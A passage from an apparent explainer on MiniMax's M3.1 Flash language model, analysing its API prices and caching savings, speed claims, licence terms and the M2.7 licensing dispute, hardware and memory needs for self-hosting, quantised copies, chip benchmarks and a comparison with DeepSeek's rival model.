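The saving is about 69%, or 67% at the dollar prices. Most of it comes from cached input, which accounts for two-thirds of M3's bill. The ratio of 100 input tokens to one output token is realistic, since M3 used 10.4 billion input and 105 million output tokens on a recent version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

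If none of the input were cached, the job would cost 21.84 yuan on M3 and 10.40 yuan on M3.1 Flash, a saving of about 52%. With 80% cached, the saving is 62%. It reaches 70% when about 97% of the input is cached at yuan prices, or about 99% at dollar prices. MiniMax's 70% figure is therefore close to the most a customer can expect to save from the price cut alone on requests below 512,000 tokens. The saving is larger on longer requests, because MiniMax charges double for them on M3.

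Customers have some control over the cached share. The service can reuse earlier work only if a new request begins the same way as the old one, so customers pay full price more often if their program rewrites its instructions on every call or keeps summarising the history. Caches also expire, so if a job waits hours for a person's approval, the customer may have to pay full price for its whole record again.

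Short chats gain less from caching. Puter calculates that a customer support bot handling 50,000 messages a month, with 1,000 input and 300 output tokens each and no caching, would cost $16.50 a month on M3.1 Flash, half the $33.00 it would cost on M3.

### What did tasks actually cost?

The calculation above assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, but one may need more steps for the same job or reason for longer at each step. Artificial Analysis's cost per task includes these differences, because the firm multiplies the tokens each model used by their prices.

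| Average cost per Intelligence Index task | M3 | M3.1 Flash | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | $0.51 | $0.22 | 57% |
| November | $1.29 | $0.49 | 62% |

钛媒体 reported the October figures, and the November figures are from Artificial Analysis's page on MiniMax. Costs more than doubled between the two months, although prices stayed the same. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index, so the two models' costs can be compared only within the same month.

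Both savings are below 70%, but this doesn't prove MiniMax wrong. The index averages agent tasks with other kinds, including short factual questions that leave little to cache. The savings also don't show whether M3.1 Flash used more tokens than M3. If the tests had the same mix of tokens as the job above, the price cut alone would have saved 67% in dollars, so M3.1 Flash must have used about 31% more tokens in October to reduce the saving to 57%. If nothing was cached, the price cut alone would have saved only 50%, so M3.1 Flash must have used about 14% fewer tokens to reach 57%.

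Other signs also suggest that M3.1 Flash uses a lot of tokens. It works at its highest effort level by default, and it averaged more than 40,000 tokens per question in 猫老板's tests. Output of 40,000 tokens costs 0.16 yuan, the same as about 19,000 tokens from M3. For questions with short prompts, M3.1 Flash is therefore cheaper only if it writes less than 2.1 times as many tokens as M3. For the 39-call job, it could use three times as many tokens of every kind as M3 and still cost slightly less.

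Artificial Analysis divides the cost by the number of tasks attempted, including those the model failed. M3.1 Flash scores considerably higher than M3, so its advantage in cost per successful task is probably larger than 62%. Cost per successful task is more useful to a company that has to redo failed work, but nobody has published it for these two models.

### Is the service three times faster?

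MiniMax says M3.1 Flash generates a median of more than 170 tokens a second in everyday use and can exceed 200. At 170 tokens a second, the 100,000 output tokens of the 39-call job would take just under ten minutes, not counting time spent processing input or waiting for tools.

MiniMax also says that online inference is "nearly three times faster", but its launch post doesn't say what speed it is comparing with. If the claim refers to the median output speed of 170 tokens a second, M3 must have run at roughly 60. Artificial Analysis measured M3 at 125 tokens a second on MiniMax's service in September or October, and a later page from the firm gives 108. Compared with those figures, 170 is an increase of 36% or 57%.

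MiniMax may have compared the new model with M3 when M3 was running slowly, such as in its first weeks or at the busiest hours. Or it may have meant the total tokens its servers produce for all customers, which can triple without any one customer getting text three times as fast. The reduced attention work and smaller KV cache described earlier would help with both total output and the speed each customer sees.

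Artificial Analysis's November measurements on MiniMax's own service are more useful to a customer:

| | M3 | M3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the answer starts, after any reasoning | 91.7 seconds | 49.9 seconds |
| Time per Intelligence Index task | 17.6 minutes | 17.1 minutes |

M3.1 Flash starts answering in a little over half the time M3 takes, but it takes almost as long to complete a task. Artificial Analysis calculates time per task by dividing the number of output tokens by the speed, so slow tools can't explain this. If M3.1 Flash generates tokens faster, it must also write more of them per task.

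If M3.1 Flash's output was 36% faster than M3's, it wrote about a third more tokens per task, and if it was three times as fast, it wrote almost three times as many. The smaller increase in tokens fits the measured costs better. In the 39-call job, a third more output from M3.1 Flash would reduce the dollar saving from 67% to 65%, while tripling the output would reduce it to 53%. The measured saving in November was 62%. This is a rough check, since the tests may have used a different mix of tokens.

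A customer who moves from M3 to M3.1 Flash for agent tasks should therefore expect better results and a lower bill, but not jobs that finish three times sooner. A lower effort level would probably shorten the jobs but reduce quality somewhat.

### Other companies' prices

*MiniMax M3.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* listed these dollar prices per million tokens on 23 October:

| Seller | New input | Cached input | Output |
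|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceNet | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.55 |
| MiniMax | $0.15 | $0.015 | $0.60 |
| Parasail | $0.15 | $0.015 | $0.60 |
| Together | $0.15 | $0.015 | $0.60 |
| Wafer | $0.15 | $0.015 | $0.60 |

InferenceNet would charge $0.20 for the 39-call job, 28% less than MiniMax's $0.28. InferenceNet's output price had already risen from $0.50 that day, so these early prices may not have lasted. The site labels InferenceNet's version as 4-bit, which doesn't by itself indicate lower quality, because MiniMax's own files store most of the model in 4 bits. The site did not yet have speed measurements for any of the five sellers.

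Other companies ended up serving M3 faster and for less money than MiniMax did. CoreWeave took 6.9 minutes per Intelligence Index task, compared with 17.6 on MiniMax's service, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3 API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. GMI was the cheapest, at $0.91 per task. A customer already buying M3 from GMI would save about 46% by moving to M3.1 Flash on MiniMax's service, well short of 70%.

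The same could happen with M3.1 Flash, though MiniMax has left its competitors less room to undercut it. Three of the four other sellers matched its price, and 雷峰网 noted that its all-day price is about what DeepSeek charges at off-peak hours. Companies with heavy, steady use can also run the weights themselves, at a cost that depends mostly on how busy they keep the hardware.

### Prices since the launch

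MiniMax was still charging the launch prices in November. Puter's guide, which was checked against MiniMax's price page that month, lists them. They also work out to the average price that Artificial Analysis gives, which is $0.10 per million tokens for a mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output.

MiniMax closed M2.5 and M2.7 to new customers on 19 October and planned to switch them off for existing customers on 18 November. Both models had cost $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output, so customers who moved to M3.1 Flash paid half as much per token. They had little choice, however, and subscribers' requests for the old models now go to M3.1 Flash automatically. A company that had tuned its instructions to M2.7 would have to test them again.

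Yicai reported that M4 costs five times as much as M3.1 Flash for new input and output, but only three times as much for cached input, at 0.3 yuan per million tokens. The 39-call job would therefore cost 7.35 yuan on M4, about four times as much as on M3.1 Flash, if both models used the same number of tokens.

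## What does the licence allow?

Anyone can download M3.1 Flash, alter it and share it for non-commercial purposes without paying MiniMax. Businesses can also use it for free if they credit the model publicly and send MiniMax one email. But if the products that use it earn more than $20 million a year, the business needs MiniMax's written permission first.

These terms are from the MiniMax Community License that MiniMax published with M3. M3.1 Flash has a licence of the same name: Unsloth's compressed copies carry the label "minimax-community", which MiniMax also gave M3. The wording may differ. M3 is named in the original licence's required credit and email subject lines, so MiniMax would have had to change at least those. A company close to the $20 million line should read the licence file that comes with the M3.1 Flash weights.

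### The clauses

MiniMax adapted the text from the MIT License, a short and very permissive licence that lets people use software "without restriction" and "sell copies". MiniMax changed these phrases to "for non-commercial purposes" and "provide copies".

Non-commercial users may run, copy, modify, publish and redistribute the model. Every copy they pass on must include MiniMax's copyright notice and the text of the permission. They don't have to publish their own changes.

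Commercial use means any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". The licence's three examples are selling a product that relies on the model, using an API to the model commercially, and deploying a fine-tuned or otherwise modified version for a commercial purpose. All commercial users must display "Built with MiniMax M3" prominently in at least one place, such as a website, a user interface or the product's documentation. Users below the revenue threshold must also send a one-time notice, which needs no reply, while those above it need prior written authorization.

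The $20 million threshold applies to the yearly revenue of the products and services that use the model, not of the whole company. A manufacturer with $5 billion in sales that put the model in a product earning $3 million would only have to send the notice. But the product's entire revenue counts, however small the model's part in it, so adding a summary button to accounting software that earns $50 million would require permission. The licence doesn't specify whether the revenues of several smaller products are added together.

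MiniMax's licence for its music model, Music 3, instead applies the same figure to a company's total revenue, according to *MiniMax commercial licensing*, a guide by Comfy, which sells commercial licences for MiniMax models. Under that rule, the manufacturer would need permission.

The conditions also cover derivative works, so a company can't avoid the credit requirement by fine-tuning the model first. The licence doesn't define "derivative work". A compressed or fine-tuned copy surely is one, but it's less clear whether a new model trained only on M3.1 Flash's answers is, because it contains none of the original weights.

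M3's licence has no clause on who owns the model's outputs or what people may do with them. MiniMax's licence for an earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, banned using outputs to improve other language models, a restriction similar to the Anthropic terms that MiniMax allegedly broke.

An appendix prohibits five kinds of use, and it binds hobbyists and researchers as well as businesses:

- producing or spreading content that is illegal under the applicable law
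- supporting any military purpose
- exploiting or harming minors
- producing or spreading false information with the intent to cause harm
- promoting discrimination, hate speech or harm against people because of characteristics such as race, religion, disability or immigration status

The military ban has no exception for defensive or medical work. None of the five items mentions breaking into computers, although the first might cover some material an attacker would produce.

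MiniMax provides the model "as is" and accepts no liability, including for infringement of other people's rights. The licence doesn't name a governing law or describe how the permission ends, so it is unclear where MiniMax would sue and what a user who broke a condition would have to do.

### Four users

| User | What it has to do | What it pays MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| University lab | include the notices in any copies it shares; avoid the five prohibited uses | nothing |
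| Start-up with $2 million in revenue | the same, plus display the credit and send one notice | nothing |
| Cloud host above the line | the same as the lab, plus display the credit and get written permission first | whatever the two companies agree |
| Firm that only calls MiniMax's online service | follow the terms of that service | the price per token or a subscription |

Whether the licence allows a university lab's work may depend on who funds it. A project for a defence ministry could break the ban on military use, and paid research for a company might count as commercial use.

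The start-up is safe at $2 million, because its products can't earn more than the whole company does. If it grows quickly, it should ask for authorization well before its product reaches $20 million, because the licence requires authorization before that point and has no grace period.

Whether a cloud host exceeds the $20 million threshold depends on what counts as the product. If the product is the M3.1 Flash service alone, even a very large host could stay below the threshold for a while. At the average price of $0.10 per million tokens, it would have to sell about 200 trillion tokens a year to reach it. If the product is the host's whole platform, a large host exceeds the threshold from the first day. Above the threshold, MiniMax can refuse permission or set its own price, since the licence contains no criteria.

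The licence is less clear about businesses that use the model through another company's API, because its definition of commercial use includes the commercial use of APIs. Under a literal reading, the business itself would have to credit and notify MiniMax. In a Hugging Face discussion of M2.7's licence, one developer expected the host's agreement to cover its customers, as it did when the coding company Cursor used a rival Chinese model through Fireworks AI. The Cursor case involved a different licence, so customers would need to ask their host whether they are covered.

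A firm that uses MiniMax's own service never receives the weights. MiniMax's *Terms of Service* refer these customers to separate platform terms. Atlas Cloud (2026) read MiniMax's August licence for its H3 video model and concluded that the revenue threshold and the duty to give credit bind only people who use the weights. It also found that MiniMax promises in its API terms to defend customers against patent and copyright claims if they meet five conditions. M3's licence offers no such protection to people who download the model.

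### Why "open source" is the wrong term

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that reviews software licences, maintains the standard definition of open source. Its *Open Source Definition* prohibits licences from discriminating against any group of people or field of work, and explicitly includes business use. The MiniMax Community License does not meet this definition because it sets extra conditions for commercial users and excludes the military altogether.

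The organisation's *Open Source AI Definition*, published in October 2024, has more requirements. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. MiniMax hasn't described M3.1 Flash's training data, so the same files wouldn't meet this definition even under a fully permissive licence.

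The term "open weights" fits this release because it means only that the weights can be downloaded. TechNode used it in its headline on 23 October. 刘's headline that day used the Chinese word for "open source", though the article more precisely applied that word to the weights.

Many developers call any model they can download "open source", which does little harm in casual conversation. The distinction matters for a company building a product, because it can use an open-source model freely but may need the maker's permission to use other downloadable models.

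### From Apache to a commercial ban

MiniMax's licence terms became looser with M1. Its predecessor, MiniMax-Text-01, had a custom licence that required credit, limited the number of users and included the ban on training other models. M1 came out under the Apache License 2.0, systems-analysis.ru notes. That standard open-source licence allows commercial use without a revenue limit or a notice to the developer.

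M2's Hugging Face page first labelled its licence "MIT", which rogeryoungh's edit *Update LICENSE* changed to "modified-mit". For M2.5, MiniMax wrote a model licence with a longer list of prohibited uses than M3's. *MiniMax Model License M2.5*, in the software licence database ScanCode LicenseDB, classes it as "Proprietary Free", meaning the model costs nothing but the licence isn't open source.

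The terms changed most sharply with M2.7, whose licence prohibited all commercial use without prior written authorization, whatever the user's revenue, and also required the credit. MiniMax at first called this a modified MIT licence, although the MIT License is popular largely because it allows commercial use.

### The argument over M2.7

A developer opened the discussion on MiniMax's Hugging Face page for M2.7 by asking whether using the model to write a commercial application required permission. Under the wording at the time, it probably did, because the purpose was commercial.

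Others were angry about the timing, because the repository had contained a more permissive licence six hours before the public release. Another developer replied that the earlier licence had apparently never taken effect. On NVIDIA's developer forum, a poster in the thread *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)* called it "wildly dishonest" to describe M2.7 as open source.

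Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, answered on Hugging Face that people inside the company had disagreed about whether to release the model openly, and that he had pushed hard for it. He called the published weights and licence "the best outcome I could get". He agreed that "modified MIT" was a poor description and said he had already changed it. He also warned that a mass backlash would help the colleagues who had opposed the release and make it harder for him to argue for the next one.

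Lee's main reason for the restriction was the poor quality of some other companies' services. Some hosts compressed the model too heavily, used the wrong prompt template or silently substituted another model. Customers then blamed MiniMax for the poor results, and these hosts took business from more careful ones. Lee also wrote that the company wanted to balance openness with a sustainable business.

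The complaint about quality is credible. FlagOS, an open-source project that adapts models to different makers' chips, measured M3 at 86.4% on the science test GPQA Diamond on NVIDIA hardware and 77.5% in its version for chips from the Chinese company Hygon. FlagOS published both numbers, but customers of a host that didn't publish such comparisons would see only the worse answers.

As the Chinese AI blog Old Zhang's AI Learning points out in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, MiniMax also had a financial motive. Cloud companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud had begun selling cheap coding subscriptions based on models they could download for free, which took customers from the developers who had paid to train those models. Lee didn't give this as his main reason, but it explains why the restriction covered all hosts, including the good ones.

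The critics had a better answer to the quality problem, which was for MiniMax to let anyone run the model but control the use of its name through trademark law. A host could call its service "MiniMax" only if it met published standards, such as at least 8 bits per number, the full context window and a minimum speed. This would address the harm Lee described without restricting anyone else. It wouldn't protect MiniMax's revenue, because a competent host could meet the standards and still charge less.

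They also objected that Lee's assurances didn't match the licence. He described personal use as free with "no strings attached", but the prohibited uses applied to personal users too. A company's lawyers would have to rely on the licence, not a forum post by an employee who had just described internal opposition.

One critic took the argument further, but unconvincingly. The critic claimed that if a hobbyist used M2.7 to fix a bug in a Linux graphics driver and Linux accepted the fix, the hobbyist would have put illegal code into commercial products, because Amazon and Google run Linux on their servers. The licence defined commercial use by the main purpose of the person using the model, and the hobbyist's purpose wasn't commercial. It also had no clause extending its restrictions to the model's outputs. The problem was real for professional programmers, though, since they write code for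 money.

MiniMax relaxed its terms somewhat. Lee said that people could write code for free with a copy they ran themselves, and the company added a clause to M2.7's licence to permit this, according to Old Zhang's AI Learning. The clause covered personal use, including developing applications, and non-commercial research at universities and non-profits, but businesses still had to ask for permission.

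### What M3's terms fixed

M3's licence replaced the general ban with the $20 million threshold. This was a large change, since a small business that had needed MiniMax's permission to use M2.7 could use M3 after sending an email. On MiniMax's page for M3, developers thanked the company for listening, and one credited Lee with working through the problem with its legal team. These developers chose to comment, so they may not be typical.

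One developer still found the definition of commercial use ambiguous. On a strict reading, almost any paid work with the model counts, but many people believed the rules applied only to companies offering the model as a service. The developer asked MiniMax to clarify this in the licence itself. The M3 licence doesn't do so, and it also lacks the clause about self-hosted coding that MiniMax had added for M2.7.

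For a small company, the cautious reading requires only an email and a line on a website. It matters much more to a large software company whose programmers want to run M3.1 Flash internally. If writing a product's code counts as using the model for that product, and the product earns more than $20 million, the company needs permission before it starts.

The new terms also do little to prevent bad hosting. A small host can compress the model heavily and still offer it, as long as it sends its notice. The licence also requires the host to display the MiniMax name, so disappointed customers may blame MiniMax.

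### Repositories with the wrong label

Some pages that distribute M3 describe its licence incorrectly. FlagOS labels its Hygon version as Apache 2.0, even though it states that the weights derive from MiniMax's. It uses the same label for a version for chips from Moore Threads, another Chinese company. The two versions had only 13 and 19 downloads in the month shown on their pages, but a company that found one of them could easily conclude that it did not have to credit or notify MiniMax.

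That would be risky. MiniMax's licence allows people to sublicense the model for non-commercial purposes, subject to its conditions, and a distributor generally can't grant rights it doesn't have. FlagOS may have a separate agreement with MiniMax, but its pages don't mention one.

NVIDIA's documentation makes the opposite mistake by listing M3 under a "Non-Commercial MiniMax License". That label fits M2.7 better and could discourage a start-up that is free to use M3. Unsloth's copies of M3.1 Flash have the right label.

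## What does it take to run the downloaded weights?

M3.1 Flash needs about 250 GB of memory for its weights, plus more for the text it is processing. The smallest server that vLLM gives instructions for has four data-centre chips. Compressed copies can run on a desktop computer with enough memory, but they run slowly and their answers differ somewhat from the original's. Most users would spend less on a hosted service.

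### How much memory the model needs

The total size of the weights is the number of parameters times the size of each one. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, 428 billion parameters take up 856 GB. At 8 bits they take up 428 GB, and at 4 bits, 214 GB. NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per parameter including its scales, so a copy entirely in that format would take up 241 GB.

Each token uses only 23 billion parameters, but a server can't load just those, because the router selects experts separately for every token in each of the 57 mixture-of-experts layers. If it picks four of the 128 experts each time and uses them all equally often, 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in a layer. Reading experts from disk as needed would limit the model to about one token a second, since one token's experts total about 7.3 GB and a fast solid-state drive reads roughly 7 GB a second.

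The KV cache takes additional memory. At 34,560 bytes per token, a text of 1 million tokens takes 35 GB, and the indexer's keys add about 4 GB. M3's main cache would take 61 GB for the same text. Each user of a server needs a separate cache, so on a busy server the caches can easily take more memory than the weights.

According to vLLM's figures, four NVIDIA B300 chips can hold 76 texts of 256K tokens at once with M3.1 Flash, compared with 28 with M3. M3.1 Flash's smaller cache alone would raise the number from 28 to about 50. Most of the remaining increase comes from its weights, which are 201 GB smaller than M3's and leave room for about 22 more texts.

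### What the files contain

The published files take up 250.1 GB, compared with 451.5 GB for the 8-bit version of M3. According to Unsloth, MiniMax stores the routed experts in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and the rest in MXFP8, an 8-bit format, so descriptions of M3.1 Flash as a 4-bit model and as an 8-bit model are both partly right.

The file size roughly fits this description. If the router picks four experts at a time, the routed experts hold about 418 billion of the parameters, which take up 235 GB in NVFP4. That leaves 15 GB for the other 10 billion, or about 12 bits each, so some of them are probably still stored in 16 bits.

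An "8-bit" label on a copy of M3.1 Flash doesn't necessarily mean better quality, because storing the 4-bit experts in 8 bits can't restore the precision lost to rounding. For example, *MiniMax M3.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* lists Parasail's hosted version as 8-bit. Unsloth's "8-bit" copy keeps the experts in NVFP4 and stores everything else in 16 bits, which makes it 9 GB larger than the original.

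The files can also take up more space in memory than on disk. vLLM's command for AMD chips switches the experts to MXFP8, probably because those chips can't compute with NVFP4 directly. If the software expands the weights when it loads them, the experts need about 431 GB of memory instead of 235 GB.

### Setting up a server

NVIDIA's B200 has 180 GB of memory and AMD's MI355X has 288 GB, according to Zyphra, an AI company that compared the two. Two B200s could hold the weights and leave about 110 GB for caches and working memory. One MI355X could hold the files as downloaded, but not if the experts are expanded to 8 bits.

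These are theoretical minimums. vLLM's commands for both NVIDIA and AMD hardware use four chips, which suits the model because its keys and values come in four groups, one for each chip. On the day of release, vLLM listed support for NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin generations and AMD's MI350 series, but did not list NVIDIA's older H100.

A typical installation goes like this:

1. Download the files from Hugging Face. At 1 gigabit per second this takes a little over half an hour.
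2. Choose the serving software, the program that loads the model and handles requests. The two obvious choices are vLLM and its rival SGLang, which 凤凰网科技 listed among the programs being adapted to the model. vLLM is the easier starting point, since it published complete commands and a package for each make of chip.
3. Install vLLM's package for M3.1 Flash. The ordinary version of vLLM lacked the necessary code on release day, and the team expected to add it to its nightly version about a week later. For NVIDIA chips, vLLM recommends version 13.4 of NVIDIA's CUDA software, which has a new instruction for expanding 4-bit numbers.
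4. Start the server with the recommended settings.
5. Send it some real tasks and compare the results with those from MiniMax's own service. A wrong setting may lower quality without causing an error message.

The main settings in vLLM's two commands are:

| | NVIDIA | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sharing the model | 4 | 4 |
| Tokens per cache block | 128 | 128 |
| KV cache and indexer keys | NVFP4 | NVFP4 |
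| Routed experts | as published | MXFP8 |
| Draft model's cache | 8-bit | 8-bit |

The cache blocks are the same size as the blocks that MiniMax Sparse Attention selects. It is worth checking the cache format before using the server, because 8-bit storage would lose nearly half of the cache space that MiniMax's 4-bit training made available.

Each request also needs sampling settings, which control how the model picks its next token. MiniMax recommends a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a "top-p" of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens that together make up the last 5% of probability. Unsloth sets the reasoning effort to "high", the third of the five levels. The effort setting doesn't change the limit on output length, so a low limit can cut the model off before it finishes reasoning.

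### Compressed copies for smaller machines

Unsloth's copies run in llama.cpp, a program that can divide a model between a graphics card and a computer's ordinary memory. Unsloth measured how often each copy's most likely next token was the same as the original's. These are five of the eight sizes:

| Unsloth's label | File size | Memory needed | Agreement, general chat | Agreement, mathematics |
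|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 129.4 GB | 134 GB | 86.2% | 94.9% |
| 2-bit | 143.9 GB | 150–160 GB | 88.5% | 95.7% |
| 3-bit (largest) | 194.0 GB | 208 GB | 92.6% | 97.4% |
| 4-bit | 249.4 GB | 256 GB | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| 8-bit | 259.1 GB | 272 GB | 97.8% | 99.3% |

The bit labels are approximate, with the "1-bit" file averaging 2.4 bits per parameter and the "2-bit" file 2.7. The 4-bit copy is less than 1 GB smaller than MiniMax's files because most of the model was already in 4 bits. Its main use is to make the model run in llama.cpp. Someone with 272 GB of memory might as well use the 8-bit copy, and someone who needs a substantially smaller one has to go down to 3 bits or fewer.

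The 8-bit copy agrees with the original only 97.8% of the time in general chat, although Unsloth describes it as lossless. The difference probably comes from the arithmetic, since the original also rounds its intermediate results to 4 bits and llama.cpp may not. The 4-bit copy's agreement is almost as high as the 8-bit copy's, and the 2-bit copy's is about 9 points lower.

It is hard to say how much these disagreements matter in practice. Many are harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms. But an agent task has thousands of chances to go wrong, and one incorrect file name can waste several steps. On code, the 2-bit copy agrees with the original 91.2% of the time and the 4-bit copy 97.6%. On work in several languages, the 3-bit copy agrees 90.8% of the time and the 4-bit copy 97.6%.

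Unsloth also reports that, in all seven categories it tested, its 194 GB copy matches the original more often than a generic copy of about 230 GB does. The company was testing its own product, but anyone can download the files and repeat the comparison.

The memory figures are for one user and a context of 16K tokens. llama.cpp usually stores keys and values in 16 bits, and at that precision a full million tokens would need another 123 GB. Desktop owners who choose M3.1 Flash for its long context may therefore not have enough memory to use all of it.

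Speed is the other limitation. The computer has to read nearly 8 GB of the 2-bit copy's weights for each token, and ordinary desktop memory delivers about 90 GB a second, so without a graphics card it can generate at most about 12 tokens a second. At that speed, the 100,000 output tokens of the 39-call job in the price comparison above would take more than two hours, not counting the time to read the input. Computers with faster unified memory, which the processor and graphics chip share, would be faster.

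Unsloth's guide has users either build llama.cpp from a proposed change that adds support for M3.1 or use a version of Unsloth's desktop program that supports the model. The automatic instructions on Unsloth's Hugging Face page install the ordinary llama.cpp, which may not include that change. Image input in llama.cpp also requires a separate file of about 1.74 GB.

### How fast is it on different chips?

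SemiAnalysis runs a public series of speed tests called InferenceX. In August, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a test for the series that replays real coding sessions by AI agents, with contexts of up to 1 million tokens. More than 95% of the test's input comes from the cache, much as in the 39-call job.

SemiAnalysis' written comparisons of chips on this test are for M3, so they are only a rough guide to M3.1 Flash. The figures here come from SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 428B · Chip comparison*, a second SemiAnalysis comparison with the same title, and a third from SemiAnalysis that covers the GB300:

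| Chips compared | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 / MI355X | 166 | 33,637 / 39,499 | $0.014 / $0.011 |
| B300 / MI355X | 152 | 42,346 / 42,766 | $0.015 / $0.010 |
| GB300 / MI355X | 149 | 35,258 / 21,452 | $0.02 / $0.02 |

A chip can serve a few users quickly or many users slowly, so a comparison between chips is fair only at the same speed per user. The totals per chip evidently include input tokens, most of them cached. In the first two lines, AMD's chip matches or beats NVIDIA's and costs less per token.

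The third line doesn't fit the others. The MI355X should process slightly more at 149 tokens a second per user than at 152, but that line shows it processing only half as much. The result probably comes from an earlier version of the software or a different setup, so it's weak evidence that the GB300 is the faster chip.

Lambda, a cloud company, measured much lower throughput for M3 on an eight-chip B200 server. Handling 32 requests at a time, each with 8,192 tokens of random input and 2,048 of output, the server produced 1,620 output tokens a second. Counting input as well, it processed about 1,000 tokens a second per chip, one thirty-third of SemiAnalysis' figure for the B200. Random input leaves nothing to reuse from the cache, and 32 requests are probably too few to keep such a server busy. A company should therefore test hardware with its own traffic before choosing it.

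SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3.1 Flash Inference Benchmarks* tests the new model at 4-bit precision, with 8K tokens of input and 1K of output. Its results aren't comparable with the coding-session figures above.

vLLM has published its own speeds for M3.1 Flash on agent work. It reports up to 418.9 tokens a second per user on the GB300. On Rubin, NVIDIA's newer generation, it reports up to 724.9 per user and up to 191,500 in total per chip. These are the best results at opposite ends of the trade-off, so no server would reach both Rubin figures at once. They also come from the team that wrote the software.

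Many of the other speedups vLLM reports are for one part of the computation, and the gain for the whole model is much smaller. Faster code for the expert layers cut the time spent on those layers by 20% but raised prefill throughput by only 7%. New attention code made attention in the draft model, DSpark, 1.3 to 2 times as fast, which cut total computing time by 5%.

The EAGLE3.1 draft model for M3 averaged 2.80 tokens per pass, so it could make decoding at most 2.8 times as fast. The actual speedup must be smaller, because drafting takes time and checking several tokens takes longer than generating one.

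### Chinese chips

According to 杨, MiniMax's list at release included eight Chinese chip makers: Huawei's Ascend division, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Moore Threads, Biren, Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar.

A model that runs on a new chip may not run equally well. BAAI, the Beijing research institute behind FlagOS, adapted M3 to several Chinese chips and compared each version with M3 on NVIDIA hardware. These are the scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test:

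| Chip | M3's score |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 86.4% |
| Moore Threads | 83.7% |
| Zhenwu (T-Head) | 73.1% |

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the Moore Threads version lost the equivalent of about five, which could easily be chance. The Zhenwu version lost about 26, too many to blame on chance. BAAI reported that the Moore Threads version did slightly better than the NVIDIA version on ERQA, a test of reasoning about images, scoring 53.75% against 52.25%.

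BAAI doesn't explain the loss on Zhenwu. Each chip has its own code for operations such as multiplying matrices and picking the highest scores. If that code rounds differently or has a fault, the router can send tokens to the wrong experts, and the errors build up over a long chain of reasoning. On Moore Threads, BAAI's launch command turns off FlagOS's versions of eight operations, including matrix multiplication and picking the highest scores.

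Both versions were also far from ready for commercial service. BAAI ran M3 in 16 bits on 16 Zhenwu chips. The Moore Threads version needed two servers with eight chips each and accepted one request at a time. The software packages date from 5 and 12 June, within two weeks of M3's launch, so later versions may be faster and more accurate.

No similar accuracy comparison for M3.1 Flash on Chinese chips seems to be available yet. The new model should need fewer chips than M3 did in 16 bits, but only if the chips can store weights in NVFP4, NVIDIA's format. If they have to expand the weights to 16 bits, the weights still take up about 856 GB. Before moving real work to one of these chips, a company should run a few hundred test questions on both that chip and an NVIDIA server.

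### Who should run it themselves?

Cost is seldom a good reason, because MiniMax's price is so low. The 39-call job costs $0.28 on its service for 10.1 million tokens, or about $0.027 per million. Renting a B200 by the hour cost $7.80 on average in mid-2026 and an MI355X $4.71, according to Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200 Infographic 2* (2026). To match MiniMax's price, each rented chip would have to process this many tokens a second, day and night:

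| | Needed to break even | Measured for M3 |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | about 79,000 | 33,637 |
| MI355X | about 48,000 | 39,499 |

M3.1 Flash should run faster than M3, so a rented MI355X that is always busy might break even. Few companies have such steady demand, and a chip that is busy a third of the time would have to be three times as fast to do the same.

SemiAnalysis' cost for M3 on the B200, $0.014 per million tokens, implies that owning the chip costs only about $1.70 an hour. An owner would then break even by keeping the chips about half busy, even at M3's speed. On the MI355X, vLLM reports up to 133 million tokens per dollar for M3.1 Flash on SemiAnalysis' agent test, while a dollar buys about 36 million on MiniMax's service for the 39-call job. These calculations leave out the engineers who keep the servers running, a cost that favours large operators such as cloud hosts.

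There are better reasons to self-host than saving money. A hospital or law firm may have data that can't leave its own network. A company that has tested its product on one version may want to keep that version for years, which MiniMax's customers couldn't do with M2.7. Researchers need the weights to study the model, and a team with unusual tasks may want to train it further. vLLM supports this with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged.

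For an individual developer or a small team, a hosted service is usually the better choice. Twenty jobs like the one above would cost about $5.55 a day on MiniMax's service, compared with about $450 a day to rent four MI355Xs around the clock. Developers who mainly want to avoid sending data to MiniMax can use another host, such as Together or Parasail, at the same price.

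## How does it compare with rival Chinese open models?

M3.1 Flash's closest rival is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, released two days earlier. DeepSeek's model scores slightly higher overall and has a much freer licence, while M3.1 Flash does slightly better on office workflows and accepts video. Which is cheaper depends mainly on the time of day. Two other Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax's own M4, score far higher than M3.1 Flash but cost several times as much per task.

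### DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017

Most of the DeepSeek figures in this table come from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. The active parameter count comes from DeepSeek's announcement of V4.1 Flash.

| | M3.1 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 |
|---|---|---|
| On sale | 19 October 2026 | 17 October 2026 |
| Weights published | 23 October | 17 October |
| Total parameters | 428 billion | 552 billion |
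| Active parameters | 23 billion | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Accepts | text, images, video | text, images |
| Licence | MiniMax Community License | MIT License |
| Intelligence Index 4.3.2 | 42 or 43 | 45 |

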